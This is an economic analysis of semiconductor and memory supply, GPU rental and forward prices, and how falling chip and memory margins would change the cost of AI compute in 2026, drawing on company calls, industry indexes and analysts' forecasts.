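TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic wafers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process, preparing the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years. Adding capacity for an existing process is quicker. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre chips, and on its October call it gave dates for four new 3-nanometre factories: Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second Tainan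 site in the first half of 2028, and Japan in 2028. It also expects capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to more than double in 2027.

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October it kept that budget but raised its sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC also said equipment was in tight supply, so it may not have been able to spend much more this year.

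Packaging may be the tighter limit. Wei said in July that TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was holding back customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T. A company with about 90% of the market rarely welcomes a rival, so the shortage is probably real. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and it can sell more if another company packages the chips.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. It had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It now says that won't be enough in either year and is looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers already want to secure orders for 2030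 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

A 30% rise in ASML's output raises chip production by less than 30%, because the new machines only add to those already running. Suppose chipmakers have 250 machines and receive 50 in the first year, 65 in the second and 85 in the third. Their stock grows by 20%, then 22%, then 23%. So even if ASML raised its output by about 30% two years in a row, wafer capacity would grow only slightly faster.

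Power seems to limit AI less than chips do for now. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October, TSMC had sent its own teams to check on American data centres and their power supply, and was satisfied with what they found. But as more chips arrive, power could become the tighter limit. Chips would then pile up in warehouses and their prices would probably fall, but compute might stay expensive because working data centres would be scarce.

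### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

Micron told investors in March 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5 made with the same process. It expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4. HBM needs larger dies, and one faulty die can ruin a whole stack.

Suppose memory makers have 100 wafers, and each wafer yields either three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM. If they use 20 wafers for HBM, they get 20 units of HBM and 240 units of ordinary memory. To double HBM output, they have to use 40 wafers for it, and ordinary output drops by a quarter to 180. They would need 20% more wafers to double HBM output without making less ordinary memory.

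By the same ratio, the wafer area needed for one gigabyte of HBM could instead make about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, worth about $45 at the average DRAM price of about $15 per gigabyte. Nvidia reportedly pays about $32 for a gigabyte of HBM4, so ordinary memory earns more per wafer even before counting the extra cost of stacking HBM. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports TrendForce's view that memory makers can use this in negotiations, because they can make ordinary DRAM if a chip designer rejects their HBM price. In mid-2026, TrendForce thought HBM contract prices could rise by 70% to 140% in 2027.

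HBM is therefore unlikely to get much cheaper until ordinary memory does. If ordinary DRAM fell to $5 per gigabyte, makers would earn only $15 by using the wafer area for a gigabyte of HBM to make ordinary DRAM instead, so they would have reason to accept far less than $32 for the HBM. AI chip designers could also make a glut worse by cancelling HBM orders, because the wafers freed by cancelling 10 units of HBM could produce 30 units of ordinary memory.

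### Where the growth in AI compute comes from

Dwarkesh Patel breaks the threefold yearly growth in the labs' compute into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from wafers that used to go into other products.

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3.0

The last factor contributes more than half of the growth, and it can't continue for long. Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Going from 86% to 100% would give only a one-time increase of 16% in AI's wafer supply. After that, compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68 a year. Over three years, it would reach 4.7 times its starting level, compared with 27 times at the current rate.

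TSMC's sales also suggest that the limit is close. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones made up 21%. If TSMC moved all its smartphone capacity to high-performance computing, that category would get a one-time increase of about 31%.

Patel's factor of 1.2 for new factories may be too low for 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3-nanometre chips 33%. Doubling 2-nanometre revenue would raise the combined total by about 20%, before any of the new 3-nanometre factories opened. But even if new factories contributed a factor of 1.4, growth without reallocation would be about twofold. Better chips could also contribute a factor of more than 1.4 a year, since designers gain speed from simpler arithmetic and faster memory as well as smaller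 transistors.

If demand for compute kept tripling, the shortage of logic chips would probably get worse after 2027, even with every planned factory open, but supply could start to catch up if demand growth slowed to less than twofold. The case for margins falling back therefore depends at least as much on slower demand as on new factories.

### New memory factories and a Chinese entrant

Memory makers have more room to expand, because they are opening new sites over the next two years.

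| Company | Site | First output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho (ID1) | Mid-2027 |
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea (phase 1) | 2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea (P5) | Around 2028 |

The dates for SK hynix and Samsung are less reliable than Micron's own date because they come from *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a report that Anthropic's Claude wrote. A new factory's first wafers don't end a shortage, because the factory starts with a few machines and customers test its chips before they buy in volume. TrendForce expects new factories to add output in the second half of 2027, and expects those factories and better processes at existing plants to raise supply by 27% that year.

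China's CXMT could bring relief sooner. It earned 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to TrendForce figures that Hetzscholdt cites. Kye-hyun Kyung, a former head of Samsung's chip business, thinks memory prices could start falling in the second half of 2027, partly because China is investing heavily, according to SemiMedia's *Memory chip prices set to ease in late 2027* (2026).

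CXMT is much weaker in HBM. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, and American rules restrict its access to other advanced equipment. In 2025 it was still developing HBM3, while SK hynix had finished developing HBM4, two generations later. So CXMT probably can't supply HBM for Nvidia's newest chips any time soon. But if phone and PC makers bought more ordinary memory from CXMT, the other three memory makers could use more of their wafers for HBM, although they would get only one gigabyte of HBM for every three gigabytes of ordinary memory they gave up.

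### What the forecasters expect

All three large memory makers predict a long shortage. Samsung said it could last until 2028 (Amir, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, 2026). Micron's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, with "greater tightness in the industry" (Slashdot, *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit*, 2026). SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 because AI investment has spread from a few technology giants to ordinary companies and national projects (Xinhua, *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom*, 2026).

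These companies gain if customers believe them, because a buyer who fears a shortage in 2030 is more willing to sign a five-year contract with a price floor. But memory makers also know their order books better than anyone else. Micron has already committed most of its 2027 supply, as Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. Those commitments make its forecast for 2027 fairly credible but are weaker evidence about 2030.

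Forecasters who don't sell memory mostly expect relief earlier than memory makers do. In September, the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market to pull back in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). In July, TrendForce predicted that DRAM prices would keep rising in 2027 and that only flash memory would become easier to get (*Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight*, 2026). By late November, it expected memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware (*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, 2026). IDC's forecast is closer to those of the memory makers, as it expects the imbalance to continue beyond 2027 in key parts of the market.

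Kyung's forecast that prices will fall in late 2027 is notable because Kyung still advises Samsung, which has nothing to gain from such a forecast. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that a rally in memory stocks stalled in July as investors also wondered whether record spending on data centres could end in oversupply.

None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. In May 2026, TrendForce raised its estimate of that year's memory sales by 61%, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion. If a specialist firm can be that far off about the current year, its forecast for 2028 could easily be wrong in either direction. Even if prices fall in 2028, memory may still be expensive. The contract price of a standard DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold in the year to September 2026, so if it halved, it would still be 2.75 times its September 2025 price.

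TSMC's chief executive, Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether there will be a dip along the way. He said that each customer gives TSMC an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because they all plan to win. TSMC therefore builds less capacity than its customers ask for in total. This makes a glut of logic chips less likely than a glut of memory, unless TSMC has also been too optimistic.

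### Which buyers go without

Until supply catches up, memory goes to the buyers who will pay the most, and phone and PC makers have been losing out. In November 2025, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 0.9% in 2026. It raised the forecast decline to 12.9% in February, 13.9% in May and 16.7% in August, according to figures collected by Hetzscholdt. In the third quarter, phone shipments were down 22% from a year earlier and PC shipments were down 20.1%.

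Higher memory prices hurt makers of cheap phones most, because memory makes up so much of a cheap phone's cost. At average DRAM prices, the four gigabytes in a basic phone would have cost about $13 in autumn 2025 and $60 a year later. The maker of a $100 phone can't absorb that increase. If the price of HBM rose from $15 to $32 per gigabyte, the memory in a B200 would cost about $3,200 more, roughly a tenth of the chip's price. AI companies can therefore easily outbid phone makers for memory.

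Lost sales of phones, PCs and other products free up a limited amount of memory. TrendForce expects HBM and server modules to take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Everything else uses the remaining 49%, so a 20% drop in those purchases frees about a tenth of the world's DRAM. AI can absorb that quickly, and purchases can't fall that much many times.

These buyers could also reduce a future glut, since many would return if memory got cheaper, though some may not. IDC's Nabila Popal said in February that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would be "permanently uneconomical" even after memory prices stabilised. IDC expects phone shipments to fall another 2.9% in 2027.

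A fall in AI investment would change the balance of supply and demand much faster than new factories can. If DRAM supply in 2026 is counted as 100, servers take 51 and other buyers take 49. If supply grows to 127 in 2027 and other buyers still take 49, servers would have to take 78, or 53% more than in 2026, to use it all. If server demand grew by only 20%, other buyers would have to take 34% more. If it fell by 20%, they would have to take 76% more, and prices would probably have to collapse first.

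This is only a rough guide, because not every server runs AI and much of the new supply will arrive late in the year. Take-or-pay contracts would also delay the effect. Still, even 20% growth, which would be a boom in most industries, could leave a large surplus of memory. According to Outlook Respawn, Kyung thinks the danger will come after 2028 if the big technology companies don't earn enough on their AI investments.

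### Signs that supply is gaining

Growing stocks of unsold chips would be one of the clearest signs that supply is catching up with demand, but they can be misleading. TSMC's inventory rose by 7 days to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was starting up 2-nanometre production, not because sales were weak. It fell to 82 days in the third quarter. Customers' stocks matter more, since chips could sit in warehouses waiting for data centres while TSMC itself held very few. TSMC says it checks customers' building sites and racks for this reason.

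Shorter lead times would be better evidence than lower prices that the supply of logic chips is catching up with demand. Wei said TSMC avoids sudden price increases because its customers couldn't survive them. Its prices therefore don't fully reflect the shortage, and they may not drop much when the shortage ends. One sign that supply is catching up would be TSMC no longer having to turn away packaging orders. Another would be ASML's customers no longer asking for machines years ahead.

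Memory prices react faster. Large buyers negotiate a contract price every month or quarter, while buyers without contracts pay the spot price. In November 2026, the spot price of DDR4, an older type of DRAM, was falling slowly but was still 63% to 70% above the contract price, according to Hetzscholdt. If the spot price fell below the contract price, contract customers would have a reason to demand cuts.

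Slower price growth is weak evidence that supply is catching up with demand. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that DRAM prices rose much more slowly in the fourth quarter, even though manufacturers were restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Total output is still growing, so the expected cut probably applies to smaller buyers without long-term agreements. These buyers may have stopped bidding because they could no longer afford the memory, which would slow the price rise without adding supply.

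Cancelled orders would be stronger evidence, but take-or-pay contracts make cancellations less likely. Customers in trouble would probably first ask to delay deliveries or swap orders for later products. Chipmakers might also slow their expansion. TSMC has no fixed timetable for the extra $100 billion it plans to invest in Arizona, and Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. If TSMC postponed those factories while ASML had machines ready to deliver, TSMC would probably have seen demand weaken before its customers said so publicly.

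## What GPU rental and forward prices have predicted

In 2025 many people expected GPU rents to keep falling. Those forecasts can already be checked, unlike forecasts of whether memory will get cheaper in 2027 or 2028. Rents fell until the autumn of 2025, then rose so much that a year later Nvidia's B200 cost almost twice as much to rent as the market had implied.

Cloud companies charge a spot rate for a GPU rented for immediate use and a term rate for one booked for a fixed period, such as a year. Most of the business is in term contracts, which customers negotiate privately, so most published prices come from the smaller short-term market.

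### The H100's fall and recovery

SemiAnalysis has surveyed buyers and sellers of GPU time since 2023. The table shows one-year H100 rental prices from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, with each range covering the middle half of the market.

| Period | One-year rent per hour | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
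| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The midpoint fell 44% from the shortage of early 2023 to October 2025. It then rose 41% in six months, to about a fifth below its early 2023 level.

The 44% fall in H100 rental prices, from $3.05 to $1.70 an hour, hurt cloud companies but not Nvidia. It cut the yearly revenue from an H100 rented around the clock from $26,700 to $14,900, but the owner had already paid Nvidia for the chip. Nvidia's gross margin barely changed, from 74.0% in autumn 2023 to 73.4% two years later. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies had plenty of GPUs to rent out before late 2025 and cut prices to keep them busy. They had probably been collecting part of the scarcity premium and lost it when supply improved. The H100 was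 also getting older, though, so the scarcity premium doesn't account for the whole fall.

Demand for coding agents and for AI-generated images and video then used up the spare GPUs. In January 2026, server makers made the shortage worse by raising prices more than their costs had risen. This led some cloud companies to delay new data centres. By March, it was almost impossible to find an H100 to rent for any length of time. Some customers renewed their contracts at the rent they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

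SemiAnalysis' composite index barely shows this recovery. It went from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the one-year rent rose 38%. The index combines spot and contract prices and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. One likely reason for the difference is that cloud companies rarely change their posted prices. When demand changes, the number of idle GPUs changes first, so a rise in idle GPUs is an earlier sign of weak demand than lower prices.

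### A forward curve that was far too low

A forward curve shows the future rents implied by today's term rates. In November 2025, the data company Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. In a note of 1 December 2026, Silicon Data compared this figure with its index, which stood at $7.21, or 84% higher.

Most observers had made a similar mistake, expecting rents for Nvidia's H100 and H200 to drop a lot as its newer Blackwell chips arrived. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a GPU would stay useful for six years. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people thought the price of compute would "keep going down forever."

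Traders on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events, also underestimated rents. The B200's rental price reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026, on an index from Ornn, another data company, and then slipped. In June the traders doubted that it would pass that high again, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By early September it was $6.38.

The surge in demand in 2026 made all of these forecasts wrong, so their failures weren't independent. People who expected rents to fall had been right for more than two years until then. One bad year shows that a forward curve can miss by a lot, but not that it will always be too low.

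### What the curve implies now

Silicon Data's curve now puts a B200 at $6.72 an hour for a 12-month contract and $5.99 for a 24-month one. If the 24-month rate is the average of the two years, the implied rent for the second year is

2 × $5.99 − $6.72 = $5.26

That is 22% less than the first year's rent. (Discounting the second year's payments by 10% gives about $5.19, so interest makes little difference.) The market is therefore pricing in a fall in rents, which a buyer might take as a forecast that the shortage will ease.

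But B200 rents could fall just because the chip is ageing. If a new chip did twice as much work as a B200 and rented for $10 an hour, few customers would pay more than $5 an hour for a B200, even if Nvidia's margin hadn't changed. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell by about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025, while Nvidia's margin held. The curve may simply reflect an expectation that the B200 will age in the same way.

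A GPU's age doesn't reliably predict its rental price either, as the H100's recovery shows. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful, contrary to the usual assumption that each new generation makes the previous one obsolete.

A cloud company may also accept a lower price for a long contract because it is safer. The company doesn't have to look for a new customer every few months, and SemiAnalysis notes that lenders rely heavily on contracts with financially strong customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices, in dollars per megawatt of data-centre capacity per year, that show how large the discount can be.

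| How long the buyer is committed | Price per megawatt-year | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three to six months | About $40 million | CoreWeave's short contracts |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) |
| Three years | More than $20 million | IREN's recent contracts |
| Five years or more | $9.7–18.7 million | IREN with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Nscale's average |

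The table exaggerates the effect of contract length. The contracts cover different chips and customers, and the companies don't all measure megawatts the same way. The companies also signed at different times, and after a year of rising rents an old contract looks cheap next to a new one. In at least one exception to the pattern, CoreWeave renewed some A100s, which are older than the H100, for three years at about the usual one-year terms.

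The SpaceX contracts have the same exit terms but very different prices. Google's reported $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs is about $11.20 per GPU-hour. Cape Fear Advisors used the filed contracts to calculate rates of $11.46 for Google and $5.27 for Anthropic. The length of commitment can't explain this gap, but different chips or signing dates might. By late November, one index put the rental price of a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, at $10.85 an hour, so the market price was close to Google's.

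Forward prices can also differ from what traders expect. Traders can buy wheat now and store it to sell later, which keeps its forward price close to today's price, but nobody can store an hour of GPU time. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, compares AI computing with electricity, which is expensive to store. Research that Xing cites suggests electricity futures can cost more than the expected future price, because buyers will pay extra to avoid price spikes. Forward prices can also be lower than the expected price. A cloud company with loans to repay might agree to $5.26 for next year even if it expected $6, because a price of $3 would put it out of business.

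In the spring, buyers seem to have been more worried than sellers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts weren't necessarily cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies paid extra to secure GPUs. In December, the 12-month rate was 7% below Silicon Data's spot index. This may mean that buyers now expect supply to improve, or just that they are less worried about getting GPUs.

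Some investors expect the opposite of what the curve implies. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects GPU rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour as AI systems improve themselves, according to Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch article. That would be several times the $28.50 an hour that a GPU would earn by doing one software engineer's job. His forecast isn't neutral, because his hedge fund collapsed in the summer after large bets on AI and he is rebuilding it with a large stake in Anthropic.

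### Why the indexes disagree

In early December 2026, the highest of four B200 indexes was 35% above the lowest.

| Index | B200 per hour | Three months earlier | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $5.52 | Average across many providers, with more weight on the largest |
| Silicon Data | $7.21 | Not available | On-demand rents |
| Platts | $8.24 | Not yet launched | Daily US assessments |
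| Ornn | $8.92 | $6.38 | Settled hourly prices |

Platts, the commodity-pricing arm of S&P Global, launched its index on 1 December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that Platts publishes 16 prices a day. The prices cover four Nvidia chips, each rented either on demand or on terms that let the provider interrupt the service, and are given both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens.

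The choice of providers probably explains part of the gap between the indexes. Most of the data come from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. Larger companies such as Amazon and Microsoft do more of their business through long contracts. SemiAnalysis gives these larger companies more weight, and if they change their prices slowly, its index will lag when rents rise. The index also excludes implausibly large jumps, which may slow it further.

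Asking prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures cover different providers and dates, so not all of the 29% gap is a discount, but a buyer who looks only at advertised prices will probably overestimate the market price.

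Some prices may come from very few rentals. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $6.88 for the H200 in late November, up 14.7% in a week, and $2.95 for the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The better memory is worth something in a shortage, but most customers seem unlikely to pay 2.3 times as much for it.

The indexes differ more on the level of prices than on whether they are rising or falling. Over three months, the B200's rental price rose 40% on Ornn's index and 20% on SemiAnalysis'. Tracking one index over time is more useful for judging whether compute is getting cheaper than comparing two.

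### Unsold servers and rising rents

Other reports from the same weeks describe a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports "a sudden overhang of supply." In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to get rid of servers they have rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has returned some chips to SpaceX and that SpaceX has cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

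Some of the extra supply comes from new American restrictions that stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips remotely, so cloud companies have to find other customers for those chips. Finn Puklowski, who runs a neocloud called General Compute, told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing could return to the market, which is a lot but not enough to cause a serious glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off drop in on-demand rents when the restrictions took effect. Silicon Data's head of research, Steve Howe, saw no effect on demand.

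The reports and the indexes could both be right. The indexes mostly cover small, short rentals, while SpaceX and the start-ups may be trying to rent out large blocks of GPUs. SpaceX was also asking far more than the market rate, so its price could fall by almost a third and still be above every B200 index in the table. But if providers hold their prices while more of their GPUs sit idle, a glut would start before the indexes showed it. Figures on idle GPUs would help settle the question, but companies with that data have little reason to publish it when business is bad.

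The prices of AI services also raise doubts about demand. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI tokens fell, and argues that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. The two prices alone don't prove this, because better software can let a GPU earn more per hour even as each token gets cheaper.

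Phillips' evidence on spending is more worrying for cloud companies. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, says that the companies using AI the most are slowing their spending the most, because they now use cheap models for much of their work. If that continues, AI labs will have less money to rent GPUs. But Howe expects rents to keep rising faster than the forward curve implies, and notes that the leading labs' token prices have stabilised since the summer.

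### Futures on GPU rents

A futures market could produce better forecasts, because anyone willing to risk money could trade on their own forecasts. Xing proposed a futures contract for AI tokens in March 2026 and considered one for GPU time.

A GPU future would probably settle in cash against a published index. Suppose a cloud company expects to have B200s free next December and sells futures on them at $6 an hour. If the index is at $4 in December, the company receives $2 per GPU-hour from the futures, which makes up for the lower rent. If the index is at $8, the company pays out $2 but can charge more for its GPUs. Either way, it ends up with about $6 per GPU-hour. An AI developer that needs GPUs in December could buy the same futures to lock in its costs.

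In Xing's simulations, token futures reduced swings in companies' computing costs by 62% to 78% when demand surged. The result depends on the assumed pattern of prices, and real contracts would work less well if they didn't match what companies rent. For example, if Ornn's index rose 40% and SemiAnalysis's rose 20%, a developer whose rent follows Ornn's index would be only partly protected by a future that settles on SemiAnalysis's.

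Xing thought the main obstacle to token futures was a lack of price swings, because token prices had mostly fallen. GPU rents no longer have that problem, since the B200 rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $8.92 in early December. The bigger obstacle to GPU futures is agreeing on a standard GPU-hour, because the price depends on the provider, the network between the chips, and whether the renter can lose the GPU at short notice.

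### From rents to chip makers' margins

Rents are high enough that Nvidia could charge more for its chips. Ornn estimates that, at current prices, a B200's rent covers its purchase price in about nine months. If rents halved, that would take about 18 months, and a cloud company that expected to use the chip for five years would probably still buy it. Nvidia's prices and margin would therefore be at risk only if rents fell so far that cloud companies stopped ordering new chips.

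This makes the sequence of 2023–25 likely to repeat early in a glut, with cloud companies losing income before Nvidia does. But Nvidia has more to lose from low rents this time, because it has committed up to $118 billion to supporting its data-centre customers and has promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from certain neoclouds if they can't earn enough. These commitments could cost Nvidia money even while it still sold new chips at a high margin.

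Rents can rise even when chip makers' margins don't. When H100 rents went up in 2026, most of the gain went to whoever could rent the chips out at the new price. Rents also have to cover electricity, buildings and interest, so a rise in any of these costs could make compute more expensive.

GPU rents are an even worse guide to memory makers' margins. SK hynix went from an operating loss in 2023 to a 47% operating margin in autumn 2025, while the rent for an H100 fell by more than 40%, and then the margin and the rent both rose. Contract prices for memory are a better guide to whether memory margins are falling.

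## How much cheaper compute would be if margins fell

How much buyers of compute would save if margins fell depends on how much of the cost of compute comes from chips and memory. On 2026 figures, an hour of compute would cost nearly a fifth less if Nvidia's gross margin returned to roughly its pre-boom level. If memory margins fell back too, the saving could be a little over 40%, but Nvidia would have to give up about three quarters of its gross profit on each chip.

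### The price of the chip

At the 75% gross margin that NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives for the quarter to July 2026, a product that sells for $100 has direct costs of $25. If the costs stayed the same and the margin fell to 62%, the price would be

$25 / (1 − 0.62) = $65.79

The customer would pay 34% less, and Nvidia's gross profit on the sale would fall from $75 to about $41.

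A margin of 62% is slightly lower than the 63% to 65% that Nvidia usually earned before the boom, so a return to its usual margins would cut the price by less than this estimate. At 65%, the price would fall by 29%. If competition pushed Nvidia's margin down to the 52% that AMD earned in autumn 2025, the price would fall by 48%.

### The rest of the data centre

Chips are only part of what a data centre costs. According to SemiAnalysis' figures from late 2025, a one-gigawatt site cost about $50 billion, including about $22 billion for Nvidia products. A 34% cut in the price of those products would save about $7.5 billion, or 15% of the total.

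Nvidia charges four times its direct costs. If it sold everything at cost, the site would be $16.5 billion cheaper. That is a third of the total, so a dollar would buy 1.5 times as much compute. The gain is less than fourfold because Nvidia's products are only part of the site's cost.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, and that the server accounts for two thirds of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar share for computing hardware, at $30 billion of the $44 billion total cost per gigawatt. If all this hardware became 34% cheaper, the site would cost 23% less. The real saving would be smaller, because other companies make some of it.

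Estimates of the total cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity vary a lot. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein put it at about $35 billion, while Nvidia's figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. Estimates can also differ because some count only the power that reaches the servers and others count the power of the whole site. Epoch AI's estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

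Bernstein updated its estimate in June 2026 to cover Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as 卜 (2026) reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* It estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $47.3 billion, up from $40.5 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell. The site holds 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The table groups Bernstein's cost items by who probably sells them.

| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Cost |
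| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's processors and switches, with their memory | $23.0 billion |
| Storage | $4.6 billion |
| Other rack equipment | $4.7 billion |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $15.0 billion |
| Total | $47.3 billion |

A 34% cut in Nvidia's prices would save $7.9 billion, or 17% of the total cost. The saving would be larger using Nvidia's own figure for its revenue, $40 billion per gigawatt. Adding $15 billion for the site itself would bring the total to $55 billion, and the price cut would save $13.7 billion of that, or 25%. But Nvidia's figure includes extra networking and a separate type of processor that many customers may not buy, so 17% is probably closer for a typical site.

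Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes the same total to Foxconn, a large server maker. The number of racks and price per rack also match, so this is probably the same estimate rather than independent confirmation. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $8 million per rack. Bernstein thinks figures around $8 million rely on outdated memory prices.

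### How much of a fall in memory prices reaches the buyer

If memory gets cheaper, how much buyers save depends on how Nvidia responds. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make. Halving the price of HBM would cut that by $1,450, or 23%. The cut would be 29% if it included the memory lost in failed packages.

At a gross margin of 75%, the B200 would sell for $25,600. If HBM halved in price and Nvidia kept that margin, the chip would sell for $19,800, or 23% less. If Nvidia instead kept its profit of $19,200 per chip, the price would fall by only 6%, to $24,150. Each dollar saved on memory would lower the chip's price by four dollars if Nvidia kept its percentage margin and by one dollar if it kept its dollar profit.

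If the memory for an AI chip becomes a dollar cheaper, the customer might save less than a dollar. During a shortage, buyers already want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, so cheaper memory gives it no reason to cut prices. Even with plenty of chips, a seller without rivals might keep part of the saving. Suppose a monopolist sells 100 − *P* chips at a price of *P* dollars. If each chip costs $20 to make, the most profitable price is $60. If the cost falls to $10, the most profitable price falls to $55, so the customer gets only half the saving. Strong competition would force the seller to pass on the full $10.

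By the earlier estimate, Nvidia recently raised the price of its servers by $15,000 when its costs rose by $6,600, or about $2.27 for every extra dollar of cost. If the same ratio applied when costs fell, halving the price of HBM would make a B200 about $3,300 cheaper, a saving of 13%. This may be optimistic, because companies often cut prices more slowly when costs fall than they raise them when costs rise.

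Nvidia's purchase commitments could also delay the saving from cheaper memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts its memory commitments at $160 billion. Nvidia's direct costs were about $24 billion in the quarter to July 2026. If memory made up 70% of those costs, the commitments would cover more than two years of purchases at that rate. To the extent that the contracts fix the price, a fall in the market price wouldn't lower Nvidia's costs until the contracts ran out.

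Nvidia can also respond to expensive memory by using less of it. According to TechNews 科技新報's *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026), the brokerage GF Securities thinks Nvidia is cutting the memory in its Vera Rubin racks, which could lower the related costs by almost 50%. If memory became cheap again, Nvidia might put it back and charge the same price for the better rack.

### Server memory and storage

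HBM accounts for less than half the cost of memory and storage in a new AI server. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack contains $1.09 million of HBM, $0.80 million of DRAM attached to ordinary processors, and $1.28 million of storage, which together make up about 35% of the rack's price. *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, 2023) put memory other than HBM at less than 5% of the price of an earlier server, Nvidia's $270,000 DGX H100.

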